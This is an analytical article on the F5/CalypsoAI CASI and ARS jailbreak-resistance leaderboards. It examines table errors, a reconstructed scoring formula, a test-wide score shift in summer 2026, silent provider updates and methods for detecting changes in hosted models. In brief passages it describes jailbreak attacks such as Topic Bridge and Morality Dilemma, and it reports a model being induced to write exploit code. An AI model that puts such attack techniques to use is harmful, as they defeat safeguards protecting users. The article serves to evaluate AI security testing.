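Carried-forward scores also make changes hard to date. Opus 4.5's ARS fell by 9.34 points between its March and August appearances, but its March score was already in the December 2025 table, so the drop happened at some point over at least eight months, not five. Anyone who treats the unchanged months as evidence of stability will overestimate how steady the model was.

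CASI also has at least one score carried forward from an earlier month. In the April 2025 table, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B appears twice, with scores of 71.46 and 52.91. The row with 52.91 is really the full DeepSeek-R1, which CalypsoAI's notes place last that month. Its score is the same as in March, while the scores of the other seven models listed in both months all changed.

### The wrong table for February 2026

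The archived CASI table for February 2026 is a copy of April's, with the same ten models in the same order and the same scores, capability figures and costs. Its heading is dated 3 February, but the table includes GPT-5.4, which was released on 5 March according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. So F5 could not have published a score for GPT-5.4 in early February.

Some of the real February results appear on other F5 pages. According to F5 Labs' February notes, MiniMax's M2 model moved into the top ten, but the archived table lists the later M2.5 instead. F5 Labs also reported a score of 98.06 for Sonnet 4.5 that month, but the model isn't in the table.

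One can work out a likely February score for Haiku 4.5. F5 reported that the model's CASI swung by 1.62 points from February to May, but its scores of 96.90 in March, 98.30 in April and 98.32 in May span only 1.42. If the swing is the highest score minus the lowest, as it is for Sonnet 4.5, the February score must have been either 98.52 or 96.70. In its March notes, F5 said that the scores of Anthropic's models other than Sonnet 3.7 had declined slightly, which points to 98.52, but the archived February table has 98.30.

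The missing table hides a much larger change. F5's April notes put GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini in the low to mid 50s in February, which means that both had lost roughly 30 points. The archived tables don't show this drop. They list GPT-5 Mini at 85.80 in January and omit it in March, when the tenth-place score was 85.82, so a reader could wrongly conclude that other models had narrowly overtaken it.

Several smaller errors can also mislead anyone who processes the archive automatically:

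- **Names:** Phi-4 also appears as "Phi4", "Phi4-14B" and "Phi-4 14b". A program that matches exact names would count the same model as a newcomer several times. In the July 2025 ARS table, Meta's Llama 4 Scout seems to have become a second version of Llama 4 Maverick.
- **Dates:** The October and November 2025 editions both have 12 November as their update date.
- **Providers:** The first table attributes Phi-4 to Anthropic, and the May 2025 ARS table attributes GPT-4.1 to Microsoft.

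F5 Labs' public data repository would be the natural place to correct these mistakes. F5 Labs' description of the data lists CASI, ARS, capability, a risk-to-performance ratio and the cost of security, but not test dates, exact model versions or any marking for carried-forward scores. If the files lack these too, readers might find the real February table there but could not tell when F5 last tested a model.

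### The capability column

F5 lists each model's security score beside its average score on capability benchmarks, which measure skills such as reasoning, mathematics and programming. These benchmarks have changed several times. In May 2025, CalypsoAI switched to a set of seven, and Phi-4's average fell from 75.90% to 40.22%. In July, it adopted an index from Artificial Analysis that combined nine benchmarks at the time. F5's introduction to the leaderboards, published that September, still gives an older set of examples, including MMLU and HumanEval.

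Phi-4's score has kept falling. Its parameters have not changed, so the fall probably comes from revisions to the index, which tend to replace easy questions with harder ones.

| Edition | Phi-4 capability | Phi-4 ARS | Risk-to-performance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 40.20% | 87.34 | 0.68 |
| September 2025 | 27.90% | 87.34 | 0.64 |
| November 2025 | 22.70% | 87.34 | 0.61 |
| March 2026 | 13.20% | 87.34 | 0.58 |
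| June 2026 | 10.40% | 87.34 | 0.57 |
| August 2026 | 4.90% | 86.14 | 0.54 |

The last column is F5's summary of the balance between security and capability. F5 does not publish a formula for it, but Phi-4's carried-forward ARS makes it easy to find one. While the ARS stayed at 87.34, a fall of 29.8 percentage points in capability lowered the ratio by 0.11, or nearly 0.04 for every ten points. This suggests a weight of about 0.4 on capability, which leaves 0.6 for security:

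ratio = 0.6 × (security score ÷ 100) + 0.4 × (capability ÷ 100)

With rounding, this reproduces all six values in the table and nearly every other value in both leaderboards since July 2025 (calculated). The figure is therefore a weighted average, not a ratio as its name suggests, and a higher value is better.

A model can therefore become more secure while its ratio gets worse. From July to November 2026, Claude Sonnet 5's published ratio fell from 0.77 to 0.68. Its CASI rose from 93.08 to 98.00, which alone would have raised the ratio by 0.03, but its capability figure fell from 53.40% to 23.20%, which lowered the ratio by 0.12. A buyer relying on the ratio would think Sonnet 5 had become a worse choice, even though its security score had improved and its capability figure may have fallen only because of how F5 measured it.

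Applying the formula also reveals mistakes in the capability column. In December 2025, F5 listed GPT-5.1 with a capability of 70.30% and a ratio of 0.65, but that ratio matches a capability of 42.90%, the figure F5 listed for the model a month later. The two leaderboards sometimes list different capabilities for the same model in one edition. In August 2025, GPT-4o's capability was 61.90% in the CASI table and 39.80% in the ARS table.

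In August, Sonnet 5's capability figure dropped from 53.40% to 41.70%, while the figures for Haiku 4.5, Nemotron-3 Ultra, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano stayed the same, so harder benchmarks can't explain this first part of its fall. F5 may have switched to a result for a different setting, such as one that gives the model less time to reason. F5 has since begun to include settings in some of its model names, such as "Grok 4.7 High" and "Claude Fable 5.1 Max Effort" on the November board.

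Settings can affect a model's security as well as its capability. In October 2025, Grok 4 Fast scored 80.69 on CASI with reasoning on and 70.65 with it off. The lower score would have placed eleventh, so only the higher one appeared in the table, listed as "Grok 4 Fast" with no mention of reasoning. A company that relied on the table but ran the model without reasoning would have used a score about ten points too high.

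## June to August 2026: a shift shared by almost every model

In the summer of 2026, the models that stayed in the CASI top ten all moved in the same direction in two of three month-to-month comparisons. Between May and June, all seven continuing models lost points, 10.7 on average. Between June and July, three of the six continuing models rose and three fell. Between July and August, all six continuing models gained points, 9.6 on average (calculated).

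The shared direction could be luck. If seven scores moved independently and were equally likely to rise or fall, all seven would move the same way in one month out of 64. For six scores, it would be one month out of 32. The leaderboard has run for nearly two years, long enough that one such month could occur by chance. Which models moved, and by how much, is more informative.

### How F5 explained the June fall

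In the notes to its June table, F5 Labs described the models themselves as having weakened. Anthropic's models had "softened slightly", Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models were "surrendering ten to eighteen points each", and OpenAI's smaller models "gave back much of their standing".

In a longer commentary on the June results, F5 Labs (2026) focused on the weak link between capability and security. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, was among the most capable models on the board but had a CASI of only 19.14. This is a difference between models within one month, so it can't explain why the same models scored lower than they had in May.

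The commentary also argued that reasoning makes models easier to manipulate, but the effect is not consistent. xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 9.18 with reasoning on and 51.95 with it off, though the version without reasoning had also fallen, from 68.64 in May. In October 2025, Grok 4 Fast scored ten points higher with reasoning on than with it off.

As further support, F5 Labs noted that the least secure models have the highest "Cost of Safety", and took a high figure to mean that a model is working hard to stay within its guardrails. But the figure appears to be a fixed running cost divided by the CASI security score, so a low score automatically makes it high. Multiplying the figure by CASI and dividing by 100 gives 8.00 for both versions of Grok 4.20 (calculated).

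### Open-weight models as controls

In *The authority trap*, F5 suggested that scores shift because providers update hosted models under the same name. That can't explain a shift in a downloaded model's score.

An open-weight model can therefore serve as a control model, an unchanged model whose score shows whether the test has become harder or easier. In June, three of the seven continuing models were open-weight, all from the Qwen3.5 family, and each lost between 10.97 and 17.72 points. In August, Qwen3.5-397B gained 12.05 points and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra gained 10.97, rising from 83.68 to 94.65. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model outside the top ten, rose from 46.58 to 74.65.

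Claude Haiku 4.5 is a weaker control. F5 Labs' August commentary (2026) lists it under an identifier ending in a version date, 1 October 2025, and Anthropic promises not to change dated versions. However, outsiders can't check this as they can with a downloaded file, and the filters around the model could still change. The model's score fell 4.69 points in June and rose 4.86 in August.

### Measuring the shift in log-odds

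Points are a poor unit for comparing these changes. Haiku 4.5 started August's comparison at 92.54 and could have gained at most 7.46 points, while GLM-5.2 had room to gain more than 50. Log-odds remove this ceiling. To convert a score, divide it by 100 to get p, then calculate:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

For Nemotron-3 Ultra in July, p is 0.8368, so the odds are 0.8368/0.1632, or 5.13, and their natural logarithm is 1.63. In August, p is 0.9465, so the odds are 0.9465/0.0535, or 17.69, and their natural logarithm is 2.87. The model's score therefore rose by 1.24 in log-odds.

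A change in the test should look regular on the log-odds scale if a model's log-odds of resisting an attack equal the model's strength minus the attack's difficulty. If every attack becomes easier to resist by the same amount, every model gains that amount in log-odds, but the gains in points differ. A log-odds gain of 1.00 moves a model from 50 to 73, from 90 to 96, or from 98 to 99.3.

The table below shows the changes from July to August. It includes two models outside the top ten, GLM-5.2 and Grok 4.3, whose scores F5 gave in its commentaries.

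| Model | July | August | Change in points | Change in log-odds (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 76.08 | 91.68 | +15.60 | +1.24 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (open-weight) | 83.68 | 94.65 | +10.97 | +1.24 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 46.58 | 74.65 | +28.07 | +1.22 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (open-weight) | 81.13 | 93.18 | +12.05 | +1.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.08 | 97.62 | +4.54 | +1.11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.54 | 97.40 | +4.86 | +1.11 |
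| GPT-5.4 Mini | 82.68 | 92.37 | +9.69 | +0.93 |
| Grok 4.3 | 16.25 | 70.28 | +54.03 | +2.50 |

Excluding Grok 4.3, the gains range from 4.54 to 28.07 points, a sixfold difference, but only from 0.93 to 1.24 in log-odds. Three of the models have files that cannot change, yet their scores rose about as much as those of the Anthropic and OpenAI models. It is far more likely that the test caused a common shift than that both companies happened to improve their models by that amount in the same month.

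June's changes are less uniform:

| Model | May | June | Change in points | Change in log-odds (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.32 | 93.63 | −4.69 | −1.38 |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 91.03 | 73.31 | −17.72 | −1.31 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 91.49 | 74.73 | −16.76 | −1.29 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (open-weight) | 92.37 | 77.58 | −14.79 | −1.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.99 | 91.26 | −5.73 | −1.13 |
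| Qwen3.5-27B (open-weight) | 88.06 | 77.09 | −10.97 | −0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 87.11 | 82.93 | −4.18 | −0.33 |

The median change is −1.25, and five of the seven models are within 0.13 of it. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4 Mini lost much less.

F5's comparison of providers also looks doubtful in log-odds. F5 described Anthropic's decline as slight and the Qwen3.5 family's as the steepest, which is true in points. But Haiku 4.5 was 1.68 points below the maximum score in May and 6.37 below it in June, so its shortfall nearly quadrupled, and its fall in log-odds was the largest of the seven models.

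### What happened to the order

If every model moves by the same amount in log-odds, their order stays the same, so changes in order show where the shift was uneven. Kendall's tau summarises these changes as the number of model pairs that kept their order minus the number that swapped, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 if the order stayed the same and −1 if it reversed completely.

Six models stayed in the top ten from July to August. Only one of their 15 pairs swapped order, when Qwen3.5-397B passed GPT-5.4 Mini, so tau is 0.87. From May to June, six of 21 pairs swapped, so tau is 0.43 (calculated).

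All six of June's swaps involved GPT-5.4 Mini or Qwen3.5-27B, and the other five models kept the same order among themselves. GPT-5.4 Mini climbed from tenth place to fourth even though it lost 4.18 points, because most of the models above it lost far more.

OpenAI may have improved GPT-5.4 Mini at about that time. Four models have scores in both May and August, and three of them ended within one point of where they began:

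- **Claude Haiku 4.5:** 98.32 in May, 97.40 in August.
- **Qwen3.5-397B:** 92.37 in May, 93.18 in August.
- **GPT-5.4 Nano:** 91.49 in May, 91.68 in August.
- **GPT-5.4 Mini:** 87.11 in May, 92.37 in August.

Only Mini finished clearly higher. The model may have improved, which would explain both its small loss in June and its better score in August, but the new attacks may just have been easier for it to resist.

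Qwen3.5-27B could not have improved in this way. Either the harder test affected it less than it affected the larger Qwen3.5 models, or F5 ran it differently. The cost column slightly supports the second explanation. Multiplying that column by CASI gives a running cost that is unchanged from May to June for the two larger models but rises from 2.70 to 2.90 for the 27B model (calculated). F5 may have switched that model to another hosting service, or the existing service may have raised its price.

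### Could something other than the attacks explain it?

The conditions an open-weight model runs under can change even when its file doesn't. Anyone who hosts the model can put a filter in front of it, change its standing instructions or adjust the settings that control how it generates answers. F5's July statement that "no classifier can be attached after download" is therefore true only of the original developer. Artificial Analysis makes such changes easier to spot by reporting refusals by the model separately from refusals by the service around it, while CASI combines everything in one score.

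Separate decisions by hosting companies probably don't explain the summer's changes. Several hosts would have had to weaken their protections in June and strengthen them in August, at the same times as Anthropic and OpenAI. The running costs implied by F5's tables also stayed the same from July to August for Nemotron-3 Ultra and Qwen3.5-397B, so there is no sign that F5 moved either model to a new service. If F5 changed the settings for every model at once, that would be a change in the test.

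The agent scores (ARS) also show no sign of a general loss of safeguards in June followed by a general recovery. F5 Labs published new ARS results for all three Qwen3.5 models in June, and they rose by 0.47 to 1.32 points while the models' CASI scores fell by 11 to 18. In August, Haiku 4.5's ARS fell by 4.00 points while its CASI rose by 4.86. ARS measures a different kind of attack, so the two scores need not agree, but a general change in safeguards should have had some effect on both.

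The sample is small, and models that gained little in August may have dropped out of the top ten, which would make the average gain look larger. But the log-odds of GLM-5.2, which was never in the top ten, rose by almost the same amount as those of the leading models. F5 Labs presumably didn't pick GLM-5.2 for the size of its gain, because it mentioned the model's August score in passing, in a story about a break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

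### Which part of the test changed

In its notes and commentaries for June, July and August, F5 describes new models and new attacks, but no change to the scoring formula, the judge or how it accesses the models. The obvious possible cause of the June shift is Topic Bridge, an attack F5 added that month. It uses an invented earlier conversation that drifts from a harmless subject towards the attacker's goal.

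F5 Labs said that Topic Bridge remains effective against larger and more capable models. If Topic Bridge had caused the June fall, the more capable models should have lost the most. But among the seven continuing models, capability and the fall in log-odds are almost unrelated, with a Kendall's tau of −0.05 (calculated).

A single new attack may also be too small a part of the test to change scores that much. In May, F5 added an attack called BiasJailbreak, and the six continuing models' scores changed by at most 2.86 points. In July, it added Adversarial Tales, which F5 says succeeded 71.3% of the time across 26 models in its inventors' tests. Five of July's six continuing models still changed by less than four points, while GPT-5.5 gained 13.12.

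August's shift is even harder to explain by a new attack, because CASI scores rose that month, and adding a successful attack should lower them. The month's commentary featured Morality Dilemma, an attack that persuades a model to reason from a distorted ethical rule. F5 Labs reported success rates of 86.7% against GPT-5 and 89.2% against Claude Sonnet 4 in the researchers' own experiments.

Three of the four models with scores in both May and August returned almost exactly to their May level, so F5 probably reversed in August whatever it had changed in June. It might have used an unusually effective set of prompts, a stricter judge or heavier penalties for two editions, but the tables don't show which. There is no sign of a similar fall since then. On F5 Labs' front page of 4 December, Claude Opus 5 had 94.65, compared with 94.68 in August, and GPT-5.6 Terra had gained 3.26 points.

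### Correcting the scores of new releases

A shift in almost every model's score is most misleading when a provider releases a new model in the same month. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 entered the table in June with a score of 91.62, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had scored 95.93 in May. A reader comparing the two could conclude that Anthropic's new flagship was less secure.

One can correct for this using the average change in the open-weight models' log-odds, which was −1.11 in June. Opus 4.8's score of 91.62 is 2.39 in log-odds. Adding back 1.11 gives about 3.5, which the formula p = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts to a score of 97.1. Opus 4.8 would therefore probably have scored about a point more than Opus 4.6 on May's test.

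The table applies the same correction to four new models. For August, the three open-weight models' scores changed by an average of +1.20, so the correction lowers the new models' scores.

| New model | Published score | Predecessor, one month earlier | New score adjusted to the earlier test (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (June) | 91.62 | Opus 4.6: 95.93 | 97.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (June) | 65.35 | GPT-5.4: 95.42 | 85.2 |
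| Claude Opus 5 (August) | 94.68 | Opus 4.8: 89.67 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (August) | 90.56 | GPT-5.5: 78.47 | 74.2 |

The correction reverses three of the four comparisons. Opus 5 seemed five points more secure than Opus 4.8, but an unchanged model would have gained more than that in August. GPT-5.5 still looks worse than GPT-5.4, but by about ten points instead of thirty.

These adjusted scores are estimates, and some are more certain than others. Adjusting by each open-weight model separately puts Opus 4.8 between 96.0 and 97.6, always above Opus 4.6 but only slightly at the lower end. If June's test had affected Opus 4.8 as little as it affected GPT-5.4 Mini, its adjusted score would be 93.8, making it less secure than its predecessor. The result for Opus 5 is more robust, because even the smallest August shift, GPT-5.4 Mini's 0.93, gives it an adjusted score of 87.5, still below Opus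 4.8. The same shift would put GPT-5.6 Terra at 79.1, slightly above GPT-5.5, so the order of those two is uncertain.

Comparing Opus 4.8 with another model supports the correction without any conversion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 1.06 points ahead of Opus 4.6 in May, but 0.36 points behind Opus 4.8 on the same test in June. The common shift does not affect a comparison within one edition, as long as the test did not become harder for one model than for the other.

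### Grok 4.3's extra gain

The common shift explains only part of Grok 4.3's jump from 16.25 to 70.28. A gain of 1.20 in log-odds would have raised its score to about 39, leaving about 31 points unexplained. xAI may have updated the model or its safeguards without changing the name, or F5 may have tested it with different settings.

The unexplained part of Grok 4.3's gain is smaller when measured from June instead of July. Grok 4.3 scored 26.99 in June, so some of its August gain only made up for a fall in July. Qwen3.5-397B, the one open-weight model in both the June and August top tens, gained 1.37 in log-odds over the two months. The same gain would have taken Grok 4.3 from 26.99 to about 59, leaving 11 points unexplained (calculated).

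The choice of scale matters even more. CASI is a weighted index, not the share of attacks that a model resists, so a change in the test need not produce equal shifts in log-odds. Another option is to compare each model's shortfall from 100. Grok 4.3's shortfall fell from 83.75 to 29.72, a factor of 2.8. For five of the other seven models in the August comparison, the factor was between 2.7 and 3.1, so Grok 4.3's change was not unusual by this measure. F5 could have produced such a pattern by replacing nearly two thirds of its successful attacks with ones that never work, or by cutting all its penalties to about a third of their previous size.

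The open-weight models' scores suggest that the shift is more uniform across models when measured in log-odds than as a factor change in shortfall. GLM-5.2's shortfall shrank by a factor of only 2.1, but its change in log-odds was close to that of the other two controls. An earlier comparison shows the same pattern. Qwen3.5-4B scored 80.00 in May, according to F5 Labs, and about 58 in July, according to F5. It lost 22 points, twice as many as Qwen3.5-397B over the same two months. Both models fell by between 1.0 and 1.1 in log-odds, while their shortfalls grew by factors of 2.1 and 2.5 respectively.

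However, none of these controls started close to 16.25, and the two scales differ most at low scores. Grok 4.3 probably became harder to break in August, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. An August score for an open-weight model that scored similarly low in July would have reduced that uncertainty. F5 tested two such low-scoring models in May, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B, but published no August score for either.

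## Models whose scores jump under an unchanged name

Some models gain or lose dozens of CASI points in months when most other scores barely move, so a test change that affects every model alike can't explain these jumps. F5 suspects silent updates, in which a provider changes a hosted model or its safeguards but keeps the public name. For that reason, it trusts dated versions more, since providers promise not to change them.

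### F5's evidence

F5 Labs compared scores from February to May 2026. Six Claude releases with dates in their identifiers each stayed within 2.5 points. Over the same months, the original GPT-5 swung by 29.9 points and Google's Gemini 3 Pro preview by 55.7. F5 attributed the larger swings to models that "ship updates under a stable identifier". It concluded that a score above 90 means more for a dated version with several months of results.

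The test can't have become much harder in general when GPT-5 lost nearly 30 points in February, because GPT-5.2's score varied by just 1.60 points from February to May. A fault across OpenAI's whole service is also unlikely, since GPT-5.2 is an OpenAI model too. Whatever the cause, it affected both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, which fell together and had recovered by April.

xAI's Grok 4 made the largest jump in the archive, from 3.32 in August 2025 to 76.06 in October. The four other models listed in both the August and October tables each changed by less than 1.5 points (calculated). In April 2026, the newer Grok 4.20 scored 89.61, and F5 Labs said it couldn't tell whether the improvement was permanent. xAI might only have rewritten the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. A month later, the score had fallen to 68.64.

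Researchers outside F5 have also seen GPT-5 change. Kirgis and colleagues tested it twice, two months apart, using a model name that OpenAI can redirect to updated versions. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test.

### What can change behind a name

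*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, in which the model stays the same but the provider delivers it differently, from product drift, in which the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. Product drift is often official policy. *Silent Updates* (2026) cites Google's statement that its auto-updated Gemini names always point to the latest stable model. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" has also pointed to a succession of versions. People who run a leaderboard that tests such a name every month may be comparing different models without knowing it.

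Version drift can happen by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone noticed, and that at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4's published CASI scores for that year all lie between 94.19 and 95.87. Either the bugs had little effect on its resistance to attack or F5's tests missed them, so a steady score doesn't prove that a service stayed the same.

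Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's safeguards but not its name. It released the model on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, after Amazon researchers got the model to write code exploiting a software flaw. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone.

Access returned on 1 July, after 18 days, with a new safety classifier in front of the model. F5 reports that the classifier redirects requests for software vulnerabilities or exploit code to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of tests but also catches some legitimate coding requests.

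F5 Labs points out that Fable 5's August CASI score of 98.01 is for this revised service. It was the model's first CASI score, so nobody can calculate how much the classifier added. If F5's attack set includes requests for exploit code, some of the answers behind the score came from Opus 4.8, which had scored 89.67 in July. Anthropic announced the change, but a customer who saw only the name "Claude Fable 5" would not have known about it.

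Security can also fall between versions with different names. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran matched attacks on three models. Resistance improved markedly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but most of the gain disappeared in Fable 5.1. A customer who can stay on a fixed version can at least test the new one before switching.

### Small swings near the top of the scale

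F5 measures stability in points, which makes high-scoring models look steadier than they are. The table below converts the swings it reported into log-odds. Where F5 gave only the size of a swing, the last column shows the values consistent with the scores it published.

| Model | Swing in points, February to May 2026 | Swing in log-odds (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.60 | 0.21 to 0.26 |
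| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.62 | 0.69 to 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.98 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.29 | 0.43 to 0.73 |
| Grok 4.20 (April and May only) | 20.97 | 1.37 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 (April and May only) | 29.35 | 1.57 |
| GPT-5 | 29.9 | about 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro preview | 55.7 | at least 2.5 |

MiniMax-M2.5 moved 15 times as much as Sonnet 4.5 in points, but less than twice as much in log-odds. The two groups remain separate on both scales, so F5 is right that some models are less stable than others, though the gap is much narrower than its chart suggests.

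The test itself may have caused part of Sonnet 4.5's swing, which occurred entirely between March and April, when the other three Claude models with scores for both months also gained. The large falls in May, however, affected only certain models. The six models that stayed in the top ten that month moved by between −0.42 and +0.25 in log-odds, while Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M2.5 each fell more than three times as far as any of those six moved (calculated).

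### Do dates and long records predict stability?

F5's six dated releases all come from Anthropic, so their stability may reflect how Anthropic trains and runs its models rather than the dates in their names. Separating these explanations would require comparing dated and undated versions from the same provider. GPT-5.2 had the smallest swing of any model on either scale, and F5 does not describe it as date-stamped, so the provider and the date may both matter less than F5 implies.

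Grok 4 may be a counterexample. In October 2025, F5 Labs listed it as "Grok-4-0709", where "0709" looks like a release date of 9 July. If F5 tested the same version in August, the score of a single dated version rose by almost 73 points in about two months. But F5's August notes call the model only "Grok4", so the August test could have used a different version.

A model's score can also change sharply after a long steady record. In the five editions from September 2025 to January 2026, GPT-5 scored between 78.96 and 84.08, a range of 0.34 in log-odds, which is less than half of Sonnet 4.5's movement between March and April (calculated). A buyer who judged GPT-5 by that record in January would have thought it steady, but it lost nearly 30 points the next month.

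A provider that promises never to alter a model's parameters can still change much else about the service. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior" after questioning a hosted model in June and again in August under the most specific identifier its provider offered. By August, one component of the measured bias had halved, while another was exactly the same. The model reasoned before answering 59% of the time in June, but every time in August in the closest configuration the study could recreate.

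### Other explanations for the jumps

MiniMax-M2.5's fall is the hardest to blame on a provider. F5 calls the later MiniMax-M3 open-weight but doesn't say whether M2.5's parameters are public. If they are, F5 could have tested the same parameters in April and May, so an update to them is unlikely to have caused the fall. The test or the hosting would then be the most likely cause, as with GLM-5.2's 28-point gain in August.

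Changing the settings and instructions around a model may be enough to change its score. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) held the attack fixed, varied only what it calls the target model's operational state, and found that the attack success rate rose or fell substantially. If F5 or a hosting company changed such conditions for MiniMax-M2.5 between April and May, the score could have dropped even if MiniMax changed nothing.

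A new attack is another possible cause, because it can lower one model's score much more than the others. BiasJailbreak, which F5 added in May, checks whether a model still refuses a harmful request when the request mentions different demographic groups. F5 Labs says a model can refuse the plain request and still fail this test "by a wide margin". That could explain why the scores for MiniMax-M2.5 and Grok 4.20 fell so far in May, while those for most of the leading models hardly changed.

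GPT-5's score fell in the month when F5 added Invasive Context Engineering, so it could have dropped without any change by OpenAI. OpenAI may instead have made a silent update later, adding a defence against the attack that raised the score again by April. Another possibility is that F5 changed the mix of prompts again. Scores for each attack would help to separate these explanations. If GPT-5 did badly only on the new attack, the change in the test would explain the drop. A change in the model or its safeguards would be much more likely if GPT-5 had also become worse at resisting old attacks.

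Gemini 3 Pro preview is harder to analyse because F5 published few of its scores. It scored 64.44 in March, and its 55.7-point swing means it scored 44.3 or less in at least one other month (calculated). A preview release isn't final, so an update would be unsurprising, but no other data in F5's commentary shows that Google made one.

F5 advises reading each result alongside the assessment date and the exact model version, but its tables seldom give the version. F5 also says its scores are comparative measures and "not permanent safety certifications", which is sound whatever caused these jumps.

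### Checking whether a hosted model has changed

Researchers have developed ways to detect changes in a hosted model without relying on its security score. An early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 by putting the same 100 sensitive questions to each and labelling the answers by hand. GPT-4 answered 21% of them directly in March and 5% in June. When the researchers wrapped the questions in a popular jailbreak, GPT-4's rate fell from 78% to 31%, while GPT-3.5's fell only from 100% to 96%.

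Customers could choose between these two versions, so Chen and colleagues didn't observe a silent update. Their results show how much one could matter to a customer whose requests went to whichever version was newest. They also measured how much answers vary when the model stays the same. When they ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey, 2.8% of the March version's answers changed, as did 7.0% of the June version's. Between the two versions, 27% of answers changed.

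A statistical test can show whether a hosted model's answers differ from the original model's by more than chance would explain. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect answers from a hosted model and a reference copy, then check whether answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source. They measure similarity by counting the positions at which two answers match.

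In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed or watermarked models, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve a model, for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published parameters, some by as much as an entirely different model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

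A leaderboard can therefore get different results depending on whether it downloads a model or rents it under the same name. Resellers add another risk. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to "shadow" services that resell access to well-known models, and found that one service's answers sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini were statistically different from the official ones.

Later audits aim to catch providers that send only some requests to a cheaper substitute. When a compressed copy of Google's Gemma 2 9B answered only some of the requests, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) detected it more reliably than earlier tests did. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) detected substitutes that supplied 10% of answers, using a few hundred requests that cost a few cents. It also kept false alarms within its limit on all 26 honest endpoints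 tested, even though honest providers run the same model on different hardware and software, which slightly alters its answers.

**Monitoring a service over time.** These audits need a trusted copy for comparison. Outsiders don't have one for a closed model, but they can compare the service with its own past. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They requested one token (a word or part of one) and the probabilities of the most likely alternatives. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when a model is unchanged, so the method compares the average of 24 readings with the average of the next 24. It reports a change only if the difference is far outside the endpoint's usual variation.

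Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models to test this method. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.915 at telling the copies from the originals, compared with 0.670 for model equality testing. The method could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the probabilities the method needs.

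The method found 37 suspected changes, 34 of which affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable. None affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The researchers asked several providers about earlier suspected changes. Fireworks AI and xAI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

One of the 37 changes affected Grok 4 at xAI, between July and October 2025. This is the best outside support for any of F5's suspicions, because Grok 4's CASI jumped between August and October. But the change could have happened in July, before F5's first test, and the method can't show whether it affected security.

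Many services return only text, so Chauvin and colleagues developed a method that needs nothing else. It first searches for short prompts to which a model gives two different first tokens about equally often, even at the minimum randomness setting. A tiny change to the model's parameters makes it produce the same one of those tokens every time, so repeating the prompt a few times reveals the change. On altered copies of nine open-weight models, the method scored 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks, while model equality testing scored 0.61 at the same price.

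The researchers monitored 53 commercial endpoints in this way for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect of Mistral 7B requests to a different model, Ministral 3 14B. The changelog also lists a redirect from DeepSeek-V3-0324 to DeepSeek-V3.1, so a host may serve a different model even under a name that contains a version date. The researchers detected changes to DeepSeek-V3-0324 at two other hosts, possibly for the same reason.

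These studies give a rough idea of how often a leaderboard's models might change between editions. The first found 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, and the second found the equivalent of about 2.4. At those rates, between 4 and 11 of the 55 models in F5's July 2026 run would change each month (calculated). The rate is probably lower for the closed models at the top of the table, because both samples were mostly open-weight models run by hosting companies. The first study found one change in 9.7 endpoint-years of monitoring at OpenAI and xAI combined.

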